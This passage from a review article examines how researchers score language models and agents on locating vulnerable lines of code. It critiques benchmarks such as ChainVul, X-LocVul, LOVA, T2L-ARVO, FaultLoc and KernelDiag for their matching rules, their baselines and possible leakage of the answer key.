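Suppose a model reports only this second flaw. Its report names the right function, the right category (a null-pointer dereference), and a line where the target flaw also takes effect, so a test that checked both location and category would accept it. An expression-level location would distinguish the flaws, because one crash comes from `fc.messages[idx]` and the other from `nntp_data->group`, but line-level scoring cannot. The explanation does distinguish them, which is the main argument for checking the reason as well as the line.

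### How ChainVul matches a report

Sun and colleagues accept a report only if it passes two checks, both judged by GPT-5.5. The report must cite every key statement somewhere, and the behaviour it describes must satisfy every triggering condition. The report on `nntp_data` fails both because it never mentions M3 and describes a different source. The order of the reasoning does not matter, so an analyst could work backwards from the crash or forwards from the null pointer.

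The first check seems too strict for the researchers' own example. N4 and N7 are both key statements, but either one is enough to crash the program, and the sink condition joins them with "or". If the judge applied the rule as written, a correct report that traced the null pointer only to N7 would fail for leaving out N4.

The rule does not penalise a report for citing extra statements, so the statement check amounts to requiring 100% recall. A report that simply lists the whole function would still fail the second check, because the list does not describe how the flaw happens.

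A system passes on a vulnerable program if at least one of its reports matches, and fails on the patched program only if a report still describes the fixed flaw. Unrelated reports do not count against it, so Sun and colleagues' F1 does not reflect the time an analyst would lose to false alarms about other things. SBVUL's statement-level score does penalise those false alarms.

To test ChainVul's rule, Sun and colleagues had experts judge whether each of 400 reports described the target flaw. The reports comprised 100 each from GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning ("thinking") and DeepSeek-V4-Flash without it. The researchers then compared the experts' decisions with those of ChainVul's rule and of a crude rule that accepts any report of a vulnerability. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement with the experts that a rule rejecting every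 report would have reached, assuming that all 400 reports claimed a flaw.

| Model that wrote the reports | Accept every report | ChainVul's rule | Reject every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no thinking | 56% | 66% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, thinking | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% | 65% |

Agreement with the experts rose from 35–58% to 66–78%. Sun and colleagues describe the improvement as around 30%, and the average gain is 25 percentage points. Much of the gain comes from comparing against a weak baseline that accepts every report. That baseline's agreement is the share of reports that were right, so it is lowest for the models that were most often wrong. Compared with accepting every report or rejecting every report, whichever did better for each model, ChainVul's rule gained between 8 and 20 points.

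The researchers did not test rules that check only the location, only the category or only the prose. The newsgroup example shows that such rules can fail, but the validation does not show how often, or whether combining statements with conditions works better than using either alone.

A disagreement rate of 22–34% is also high compared with the judges of prose described earlier, which disagreed with people about 5% of the time. This may be because ChainVul's judge has more to check than the one Lu and colleagues used, and a strict reading of the key-statement rule would make it reject some reports that experts accept. Sun and colleagues do not break the errors down in a way that would confirm this. They did find that the four models ranked in the same order whether people or the judge did the matching.

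### Similar accounts, different statements

One of ChainVul's checks on its own answer key compares models' accounts of the same flaws in prose and, separately, in program statements. This comes closer than any other published result to addressing whether a written explanation pinpoints a statement.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.3-codex to build the chains. They gave it the patch for each flaw and a summary of the flaw's public record, including linked discussions and code changes. Starting from the patched statements, the model repeatedly queried Joern, a program-analysis tool, for related code until it had enough to explain the flaw. Software discarded any statement whose line number and text did not match the source file. The model then wrote the triggering conditions.

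To test whether the chains depended on the model, the researchers repeated the extraction on 100 CVEs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet produced no chains for seven CVEs that it classed as incomplete, which left 93. For each pair of models, the researchers measured the overlap between their sets of key statements. They also turned each chain into a plain-language description, and two authors judged whether the descriptions of each CVE were consistent with one another.

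| Pair of models | Descriptions consistent | Overlap of key statements (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-codex | 95.7% | 68.4% |

Two lists of ten statements that have seven in common get an F1 of 70%. The models therefore explained almost every flaw in nearly the same way but chose noticeably different statements to support their explanations. Sun and colleagues present both sets of figures as evidence that their method does not depend on one model. The figures also show that two explanations a reader would call the same can rest on different lines, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to recover a location from prose.

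In the newsgroup example, for instance, one model might list M3, N4 and N7 as key statements. Another might leave out N4 and list N2, the line that stores the pointer, as a key statement instead of a supporting one. Both could write that "the function uses the result of `mutt_mem_calloc` without checking it, and the result is null when `length` is zero". Their descriptions would agree completely, but their lists would share only two of three key statements, for an F1 of 67%.

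Neither model in that case made a mistake that would mislead an analyst, and some of the measured disagreement is probably similarly harmless, because the boundary between key and supporting statements is partly a matter of judgement. The published figures do not separate these differences from cases in which a model chose an irrelevant line.

The two columns also measure agreement on different scales. Each pair of descriptions was judged yes or no, so small differences did not affect the score. The statement score falls a little with every line that only one model lists. A yes-or-no judgement of whether two lists pointed to the same place might have shown much higher agreement. The gap of 20 to 27 points is therefore not the share of flaws that prose fails to locate.

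The descriptions were summaries of the chains, not independent explanations. Summarising drops detail, including the detail on which the chains differed, so the descriptions agree more easily than explanations that three models wrote freely would.

Most importantly, the models already knew what was wrong and roughly where, because they had the patch and the public record. All three were restating the same sources, which probably explains much of the agreement between their written explanations. A model examining unfamiliar code without this help could get the explanation entirely wrong, as happened with `get_conn_text` and the `tmp_path` function. Still, if models with the patch choose different statements, models without it seem unlikely to agree more closely.

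Models can agree and still be wrong. The researchers checked correctness only for GPT-5.3-codex, on 100 flaws. Three people marked the key statements without seeing the extracted chains, then settled their differences. The model had found 87.8% of the statements they marked, but this figure does not show how many unnecessary statements it also chose. The annotators judged its triggering conditions correct for 98 of the 100 flaws, but they had seen the model's version first, which may have made them readier to accept it. The reasons again scored higher than the statements, but the two measures are still hard to compare.

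The structured record in VERA, Hu and colleagues' tool, resembles a chain in that it ties each claim to an operation in the code. But VERA's check, unlike ChainVul's, doesn't require the answer in advance, so of the two, only VERA's approach could help an analyst with a new report.

### When the line comes first

Most of the evidence so far concerns models that name a line and explain it together. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) instead uses one model to name a line and another to explain it. This let Le and Huynh ask whether choosing the line more accurately leads to a better explanation.

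Their system runs three small models in sequence. UniXCoder decides whether a C or C++ function is vulnerable and predicts a CWE category. CodeT5, trained for the task, writes out the line it considers faulty. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder then explains the flaw. The line-writing step follows *LocVul*, in which Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues had the model generate a line and then replaced it with the most similar real line in the function. They described this matching as a way to mitigate hallucination.

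Le and Huynh found that 90.83% of the lines CodeT5 generated did not match any line of the source, even after they ignored differences in layout. A generated line may differ from a real one by a single variable name and still clearly identify it, so a mismatch does not always mean a wrong answer. But the figure shows how rarely a model of this size can copy a line exactly, which matters for any test that compares quoted code with an answer key.

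Replacing each generated line with the nearest real one guarantees that the answer exists in the file, but not that it is the faulty line. Choosing the nearest line by comparing characters gave the right first choice in 83.79% of cases, so about one in six was a real line but the wrong one. Comparing meanings, as LocVul does, gave 82.21%. A real but wrong line may be harder to catch than an invented one, because software can detect that a line is missing from the file but not that a real line isn't the faulty one.

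The effect of the replacement itself is unclear. Le and Huynh also report 83.06% for "raw generation", not significantly different from 83.79%, but they no longer have the code or individual outputs that would show how they ranked lines for that row. Exact matching alone found the right line first in 41.60% of cases. That would be impossible if the model wrote one line per function and only 9% of the lines existed, so the 90.83% must count something other than functions, perhaps several generated lines for each.

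The researchers chose 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of weakness, and had Qwen2.5-Coder explain each one four times, with different information each time. Two people scored the 200 explanations without being told which information the model had received, although they could often guess. They rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on four questions and noted whether it contained an unsupported claim.

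| Information given with the function | Root cause correct | Supported by the code | Fits the CWE category | Repair useful | Contains an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Predicted line and category | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Correct line and category | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

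Adding a predicted line raised the score for support from 2.27 to 3.42, a statistically significant increase, but did not improve the account of the root cause. With the line, the model could refer to specific code, but it did not understand the flaw any better. Adding a predicted category made no significant difference to any score.

Giving the model the correct line and category raised the support score further, to 4.43, and the category score to 3.70. The second gain is expected, since the model had been given the category. The root-cause score rose only from 1.34 to 1.86 out of 5, which was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons. About nine in ten explanations still contained a claim that the raters found unsupported. Because Le and Huynh supplied the line and category together, the effect of the line alone cannot be determined from these results.

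An earlier run of the system illustrates the problem, although it is not among the 50 cases and the researchers have lost its log. On a flaw in tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, the system chose the right family of weakness and correctly mentioned a missing bounds check in its explanation. But it called the result a buffer overflow, when the program was reading outside its memory, not writing.

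X-LocVul is a preprint about small models, and Le and Huynh acknowledge its gaps. They have lost the exact prompt for the explanations and the instructions they gave the raters. They collected only one answer for each function and condition, at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. They also excluded functions where any part of the system failed to produce an output, which may have removed the hardest cases. The two raters agreed closely on the four marked scales, but their agreement on unsupported claims was only moderate after correcting for chance.

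The result seems to conflict with SBVUL, in which a right line almost always came with a right reason. Model size probably explains part of the difference, since even SBVUL's smallest model had 27 billion parameters. The source of the line also matters. SBVUL's models found their lines by analysing the code, so a right line was a sign that the analysis had worked. Qwen2.5-Coder was given its line and had to work out the reason afterwards, like the students in Parnin and Orso's experiment who clicked on the faulty statement and kept searching.

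## Finding the statement in long functions and whole code bases

Liu and colleagues' objection to prose explanations concerned programs with hundreds of lines, but the median function in SecVulEval and SBVUL had fewer than 100 lines. Some researchers have given a model a longer function or file and asked for the faulty line. Others have given an agent a whole project, often with a crash report, and let it search.

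### How accuracy falls with length

Li, Zhang and colleagues (*If LLMs Would Just Look*, 2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, code known to contain a vulnerability and asked which lines were at fault. They asked ten times about each program, combined the answers into a suspicion score for each line, and checked whether the highest-scoring line was in the answer key. They compared this approach with their own line-by-line method. The last column of the table gives the rough chance that a line picked at random would be right, calculated from the average number of lines and the average number of lines in the answer key for each dataset.

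| Programs | Average lines | Direct answer, top-1 | Line-by-line method, top-1 | Random line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java methods | 23 | 34.6% | 56.2% | 13% |
| Python methods | 29 | 35.4% | 40.8% | 14% |
| C and C++ functions | 60 | 20.6% | 24.5% | 7% |
| Solidity contracts | 119 | 25.8% | 81.3% | 1% |
| Java files | 168 | 10.8% | 36.2% | 4% |
| Python files | 203 | 13.2% | 19.6% | 3% |
| C files | 230 | 5.1% | 35.8% | 2% |

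When asked directly, the model ranked a faulty line first for about a third of the short methods but for only one C file in 20. Much of this drop occurs because a longer program has more wrong lines to choose from. If we exclude the Solidity contracts, which contain only five simple kinds of flaw, the model did roughly two to five times better than chance, and this ratio did not decline steadily with length. The results are therefore weak evidence that the model understood long code less well than short code, although a first guess that is wrong 19 times out of 20 is still of little use to an analyst.

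### The claim about 300 lines

Li and colleagues also state that accuracy fell below 5% once the code exceeded 300 lines. In *CTX-Coder* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zheng and colleagues repeat this figure as a finding about "detection accuracy" and conclude that real code "far exceeds the effective processing range" of current methods based on language models.

The source is a single graph of top-1 accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. It measures localisation, since every program contained a flaw and the model only had to locate it. The graph pools all seven datasets, so its longest programs must be mostly whole files and its shortest mostly single methods, with different languages and answer keys. Li and colleagues also removed every program over 4,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a line, "beyond 300 lines" therefore covers little more than 300 to 400 lines. The graph dates from 2024 and does not cover larger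 models.

The experiments in *CTX-Coder* show a less dramatic decline with length, although they measure whether a model names the right CWE category, not the location. The paper trained several models on part of its own dataset and grouped the test programs by length. Llama 3.1 8B, the model behind the 300-line claim, had an F1 of 0.71 on programs under 150 lines, 0.42 on those from 150 to 299, and 0.36 on longer ones. Qwen 2.5 14B went from 0.77 to 0.58 and then 0.54. Neither model's score collapsed at 300 lines. The paper's own model, also called CTX-Coder, went from 0.84 to 0.80 and then 0.59. The abstract reports only the first of these drops, as 5.01%. The full drop is 29.5%, about the same as for Qwen 2.5 14B.

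### Checking one line at a time

Li and colleagues based their method on an experiment with one program. They planted a flaw at line 70, but the model identified lines 18, 82 and 92 as faulty. Its attention weights, which determine how strongly each earlier part of the text influences the next word, were high on those three lines and low on line 70. When told to "pay attention to line 70", the model found the flaw. It did not report a flaw in the correct version of the program when given the same instruction.

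The LOVA method highlights each line of a program in turn, because an analyst does not know in advance which line to highlight. It numbers the lines and runs the model once on an ordinary prompt. It then runs the model again for each line, telling it to attend to that line, and records how the attention weights change. A file of 230 lines therefore needs 231 runs. A small neural network, trained on programs with known flaws, turns the changes in attention into a score for each line.

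On C files, LOVA raised top-1 accuracy from 5.1% to 35.8%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it only to 7.3%. The direct answers listed so many lines that they included 45.1% of those marked as faulty in the answer key, but only 2.4% of the lines they listed were correct. LOVA found only 10.5% of the marked lines, but 29.9% of the lines it listed were correct, so an analyst would check far fewer harmless ones.

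It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from checking each line. For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained the scoring network on four fifths of the programs and tested it on the rest, while the model that answered directly was not trained this way. LOVA also did better on C files than on the much shorter C and C++ functions. The network may have learned what lines labelled as faulty tend to look like in a particular dataset.

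### Harmless edits and the position of the fault

Li and colleagues compared different programs of different lengths. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, kept the fault and changed the code around it. They planted one-line faults in 1,307 Python and Java programs of at least 50 lines. The faults were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early, not vulnerabilities. They gave each model the program and a description of what it should do, and asked for the faulty line.

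Whenever a model succeeded, the researchers edited the program without changing what it does, then asked the same model again. They created 750,013 tasks. In 78% of cases across the ten models, the edits led a model to miss a fault it had already found.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a wrong loop limit in a program that places queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. After the researchers gave one function and one variable misleading names and added a misleading comment, the model instead blamed a harmless line that adds an empty list to the results.

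The table gives the average share of faults that the models still found after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Faults still found |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29.0% |
| Misleading comments | 25.6% |
| Added code that never runs | 20.4% |
| Functions put in a different order (Java only) | about 17% |

As the number of times an edit was applied rose from one to eight, average accuracy fell from 42.9% to 29.3% on Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% on Java. Of these studies, this one comes closest to varying length alone, because added comments and unused code lengthen a program without changing the fault. But the additions were also meant to distract, so the decline is not purely an effect of length.

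The fault's position mattered too. Haroon and colleagues planted faults at random positions within each quarter of a program's lines. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter and only 6% in the last. If each quarter received a similar number of faults, a model was about nine times as likely to find a fault in the first quarter as one in the last. The researchers attribute this to attention weakening over long inputs.

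Miscounting could produce the same pattern. Software compared the line number in each answer with the recorded one, and the published prompt does not mention numbered lines. If the code came without numbers, a model would have had to count lines, and its errors would grow with distance down the file and with each inserted line. Some mistakes were clearly more than miscounting. In a car simulation program, for instance, a model identified a logging call inside code that never runs as the fault.

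The 78% also probably overstates the effect of the edits. The researchers retested only programs that a model had already solved, and some of those successes would have been luck. They do not report retesting the unedited programs, which would have shown how often a model misses a fault on a second attempt even without an edit. That could be often, since Xiao and colleagues had found that when models were asked repeatedly about real bugs, they gave inconsistent answers for most of them.

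The pooled figure also combines very different models. Six were commercial (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and four were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ). The commercial models handled the edits better. Before any edits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 located 32–83% of the faults, depending on fault type and language, compared with 6–16% for Llama 3.1.

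Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a model released in the second half of 2026. Pinzger and colleagues have tested newer models such as Opus 5.5, but only on SBVUL's fairly short functions.

### When the relevant code is somewhere else

Even a short function may not contain enough to explain its flaw. In the newsgroup example from the previous section, the null pointer came from a function in a different file. Sun and colleagues found that, among ChainVul's 1,000 real C and C++ flaws, the developers' patch changed multiple functions in 40.8% of cases, but the chain of statements needed to understand the flaw spanned multiple functions in 70.3%.

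Sun and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 300 flaws and compared giving models only the code blocks that the patch changed with giving them every block in the chain. Where the two inputs differed, the full chain raised the F1 of all four models tested (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without thinking) by 7.5–13.0%.

The fuller input was also short, with a median of about 2,200 tokens, or perhaps 220 lines. Sun and colleagues tried simpler methods, such as including whole files or every function that calls the patched one. The resulting inputs were 3 to 100 times as long but missed more of the key statements. Selecting the right code therefore matters more than supplying a lot of it, but only someone who already understands the flaw can select it this way.

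An agent has to choose for itself which code to examine. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) compares existing tests and shows that many make this easier by revealing part of the answer. VulEval supplies the function, and the benchmark that Sun and Meng used for DREA supplies the function and its file path. In CyberGym, where agents try to write an input that crashes a program, the description gives the approximate location. The new benchmark gives no location, so the agent must search the whole project, but it scores only whether the agent names the right file.

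### From a crash to a line

Analysts often start with a crash. *From Trace to Line* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces T2L-ARVO, a test built around this situation. It has 50 vulnerabilities from real C and C++ projects, ten from each of five families, including buffer overflows and uses of uninitialised memory. Each comes with an input that crashes the program.

T2L-Agent first splits the project into chunks that roughly follow its functions (5,441 chunks in one project). It then runs the program on the crashing input with tools that report illegal memory accesses and list the function calls in progress at the time. The model uses this evidence to propose a ranked list of files and lines. Two optional steps extend the search. In refinement, the agent rereads the code it has flagged and proposes more candidates. In divergence tracing, it follows several separate lines of reasoning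 from the same evidence and pools the results. Each case had a budget of one dollar.

Xi and colleagues report two rates. Detection measures whether the agent flagged the right chunk, and localisation measures recall of the exact line. Since every program has a flaw, what they call detection is a coarse form of localisation.

| Model | Basic agent: right chunk | Basic agent: right line | With divergence tracing: right chunk | With divergence tracing: right line |
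|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.3% | 41.7% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.0% | 38.5% | 52.0% | 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.9% | 30.5% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.3% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 37.4% | 5.9% | 51.2% | 54.8% |

With the basic agent, a model could reach the right chunk much more often than it found the faulty line. GPT-4o mini reached the right chunk as often as GPT-5 but found about half as many of the lines. Qwen3 Next reached the right chunk in more than a third of cases but almost never found the line.

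The abstract reports up to 58.0% detection and 54.8% localisation, but the first figure is from GPT-5 and the second from Qwen3 Next. GPT-5's best localisation rate was 52.0%.

With divergence tracing, the gap between the line and chunk rates almost disappears, partly because of how Xi and colleagues count. Recall does not penalise wrong candidates, so an agent that pools several lists will tend to score higher even if it reasons no better. Without the number of candidates per case, readers cannot tell how many lines an analyst would have to read. For two of the models, the line rate is even higher than the chunk rate, which would be impossible if each case counted only as found or not found, because a correct line is always in a correct chunk. The two rates must use different denominators, but Xi and colleagues give a formula only for the line rate.

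A more serious problem is that the paper leaves unclear whether the agent had help from the answer key while it was working. In their case study, Xi and colleagues describe the agent comparing its candidates with the key during the run and refining them over several rounds until it scored 100%. Elsewhere they write that the planning model uses "success indicators" to decide whether to continue. If those indicators came from the key, the agent had help that no analyst would have, and the rates are an upper bound.

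Xi and colleagues also switched off the component that gathers the crash evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 then scored 0% on both rates in every family. That result is consistent with having to search thousands of chunks on a one-dollar budget. It also means that the scores in the table measure how well a model traces a flaw back from a crash, rather than how well it spots the flaw by reading the code.

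### Repairing the place where the program crashes

A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program failed, and the cause may not be among them. *KernelDiag* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a crash in ext4, a Linux file system, after someone mounts a corrupted disk image. The function `__ext4_fill_super` reads the disk's header and accepts a flag that should not be there, which makes the kernel skip some safety checks. Later, a directory lookup reaches `ext4_es_cache_extent`, where a check detects an impossible range of disk blocks and halts the kernel. The crash report lists the second function but not the first.

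Suppose an agent edits `ext4_es_cache_extent` so that it returns an error instead of halting. Evaluations of automatic repair typically replay the crashing input and run the project's ordinary tests. The patch would pass, because the kernel would no longer halt on this disk image and healthy disks would work as before. But the root cause would remain, because the kernel would still accept the flag and skip the checks, and a different corrupted image could cause a failure somewhere else.

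*FaultLoc*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this directly on 900 real vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects. The agent receives a bug report and an input that demonstrates the flaw, and has to name the code responsible instead of writing a patch. The researchers compare its answer with the lines that the developers changed. Even frontier agents reached only 40% overlap with those lines, and they often chose the wrong file.

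The 40% figure comes from the paper's abstract, which doesn't include the agents' names or the formula for overlap. It is also measured against the developers' patch, and a reasonable answer can differ from that patch. Such differences are a weaker explanation for the file-level errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, successful repairs of the same bug seldom changed different files, although those were ordinary bugs.

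Wang and colleagues tested their system, KernelDiag, on 279 kernel crashes and found that it did much better when the crash evidence named the faulty function. KernelDiag uses several agents based on DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, to study the crash report, the system calls that triggered the crash and the kernel's log. This material named the faulty function in 164 cases, and KernelDiag ranked that function first in 53% of them. In the other 115 cases, it ranked the faulty function first 5% of the time, and two older systems running on the same model never did. KernelDiag's top ten guesses included the faulty function in 35% of these harder cases.

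It was hard to tell from the written explanations when a location was wrong. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, with access to the developers' patch, rate each explanation from 1 to 5. KernelDiag's explanations scored 3.65 for consistency with the real cause when it had chosen the right function and 2.48 when it had chosen the wrong one. For clarity, the scores were 4.28 and 4.18, a difference that was not statistically significant. An analyst without the patch could judge an explanation's clarity but not its consistency with the patch, and so could easily trust an explanation of the wrong function.

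A right location could also come with a wrong explanation. For the ext4 crash, KernelDiag correctly blamed `__ext4_fill_super`, and Wang and colleagues present its answer as a good example. But the explanation they print attributes the problem to corrupted checksums that the kernel detects and then ignores, and it does not mention the flag, which the developers identified as the cause. Someone who followed it would open the right function but might well fix the wrong thing.

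### Reading a statement and recognising it

An agent that misses a flaw in a large project may never have opened the relevant code, or it may have read the code without recognising the flaw. Better search would help only in the first case. Sun and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by testing two agent programs, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, each running on GPT-5.5 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with thinking disabled.

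They first recorded which parts of the code each agent opened and compared them with the key statements for 100 flaws. Agents had opened 95.6% of the key statements on average when they found the flaw and 87.2% when they missed it, so the agents had most of the evidence even when they failed.

Unread code could still account for a sizeable minority of the failures, not just 13%. If every flaw had three key statements, the average would be about 87% if agents had opened all three in six out of ten missed cases and only two in the other four. In those four cases, the unopened statement could be the one that mattered. The average may also overstate how much agents read, because an agent that displays a whole file counts as having opened every statement in it.

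A second experiment gives stronger support. Sun and colleagues replaced every irrelevant line in the project with a placeholder and told the agents where the remaining code was. Scores barely improved with either model, though they should have risen a great deal if searching were the main obstacle. The size of the project was apparently not what held these agents back.

The researchers then gave the models the same relevant code without an agent program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 was 11.7% higher with the agent than without it, while GPT-5.5 did 0.5–1.4% worse with the agent. Apparently, GPT-5.5 already got as much from the code as it could in a single reading, and its remaining errors came from failing to recognise the flaw.

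The set-up might make the agents look better at searching than they are. Sun and colleagues describe testing both agents and plain models with the patched code as a starting point. If the agents in the first experiment began from the functions that the developers later changed, much of the search was already done for them. The T2L-Agent results, in which GPT-5 found nothing without crash evidence, suggest that starting without any clues is much harder.

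Studies of ordinary software tasks point in a similar direction, but they differ on whether agents read the relevant lines. In *ContextBench* (2026), which covers 1,136 tasks with relevant code marked by experts, agents often inspected that code but failed to retain it or use it in the final patch. They also tended to retrieve a lot of surrounding code, which raised recall but lowered precision. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* reports that on SWE-Explore, a benchmark that scores only the search phase, agents reach the right file but miss the crucial lines in it. The disagreement may come from what each test counts as finding code, because an agent can display a file without picking out the lines that matter.
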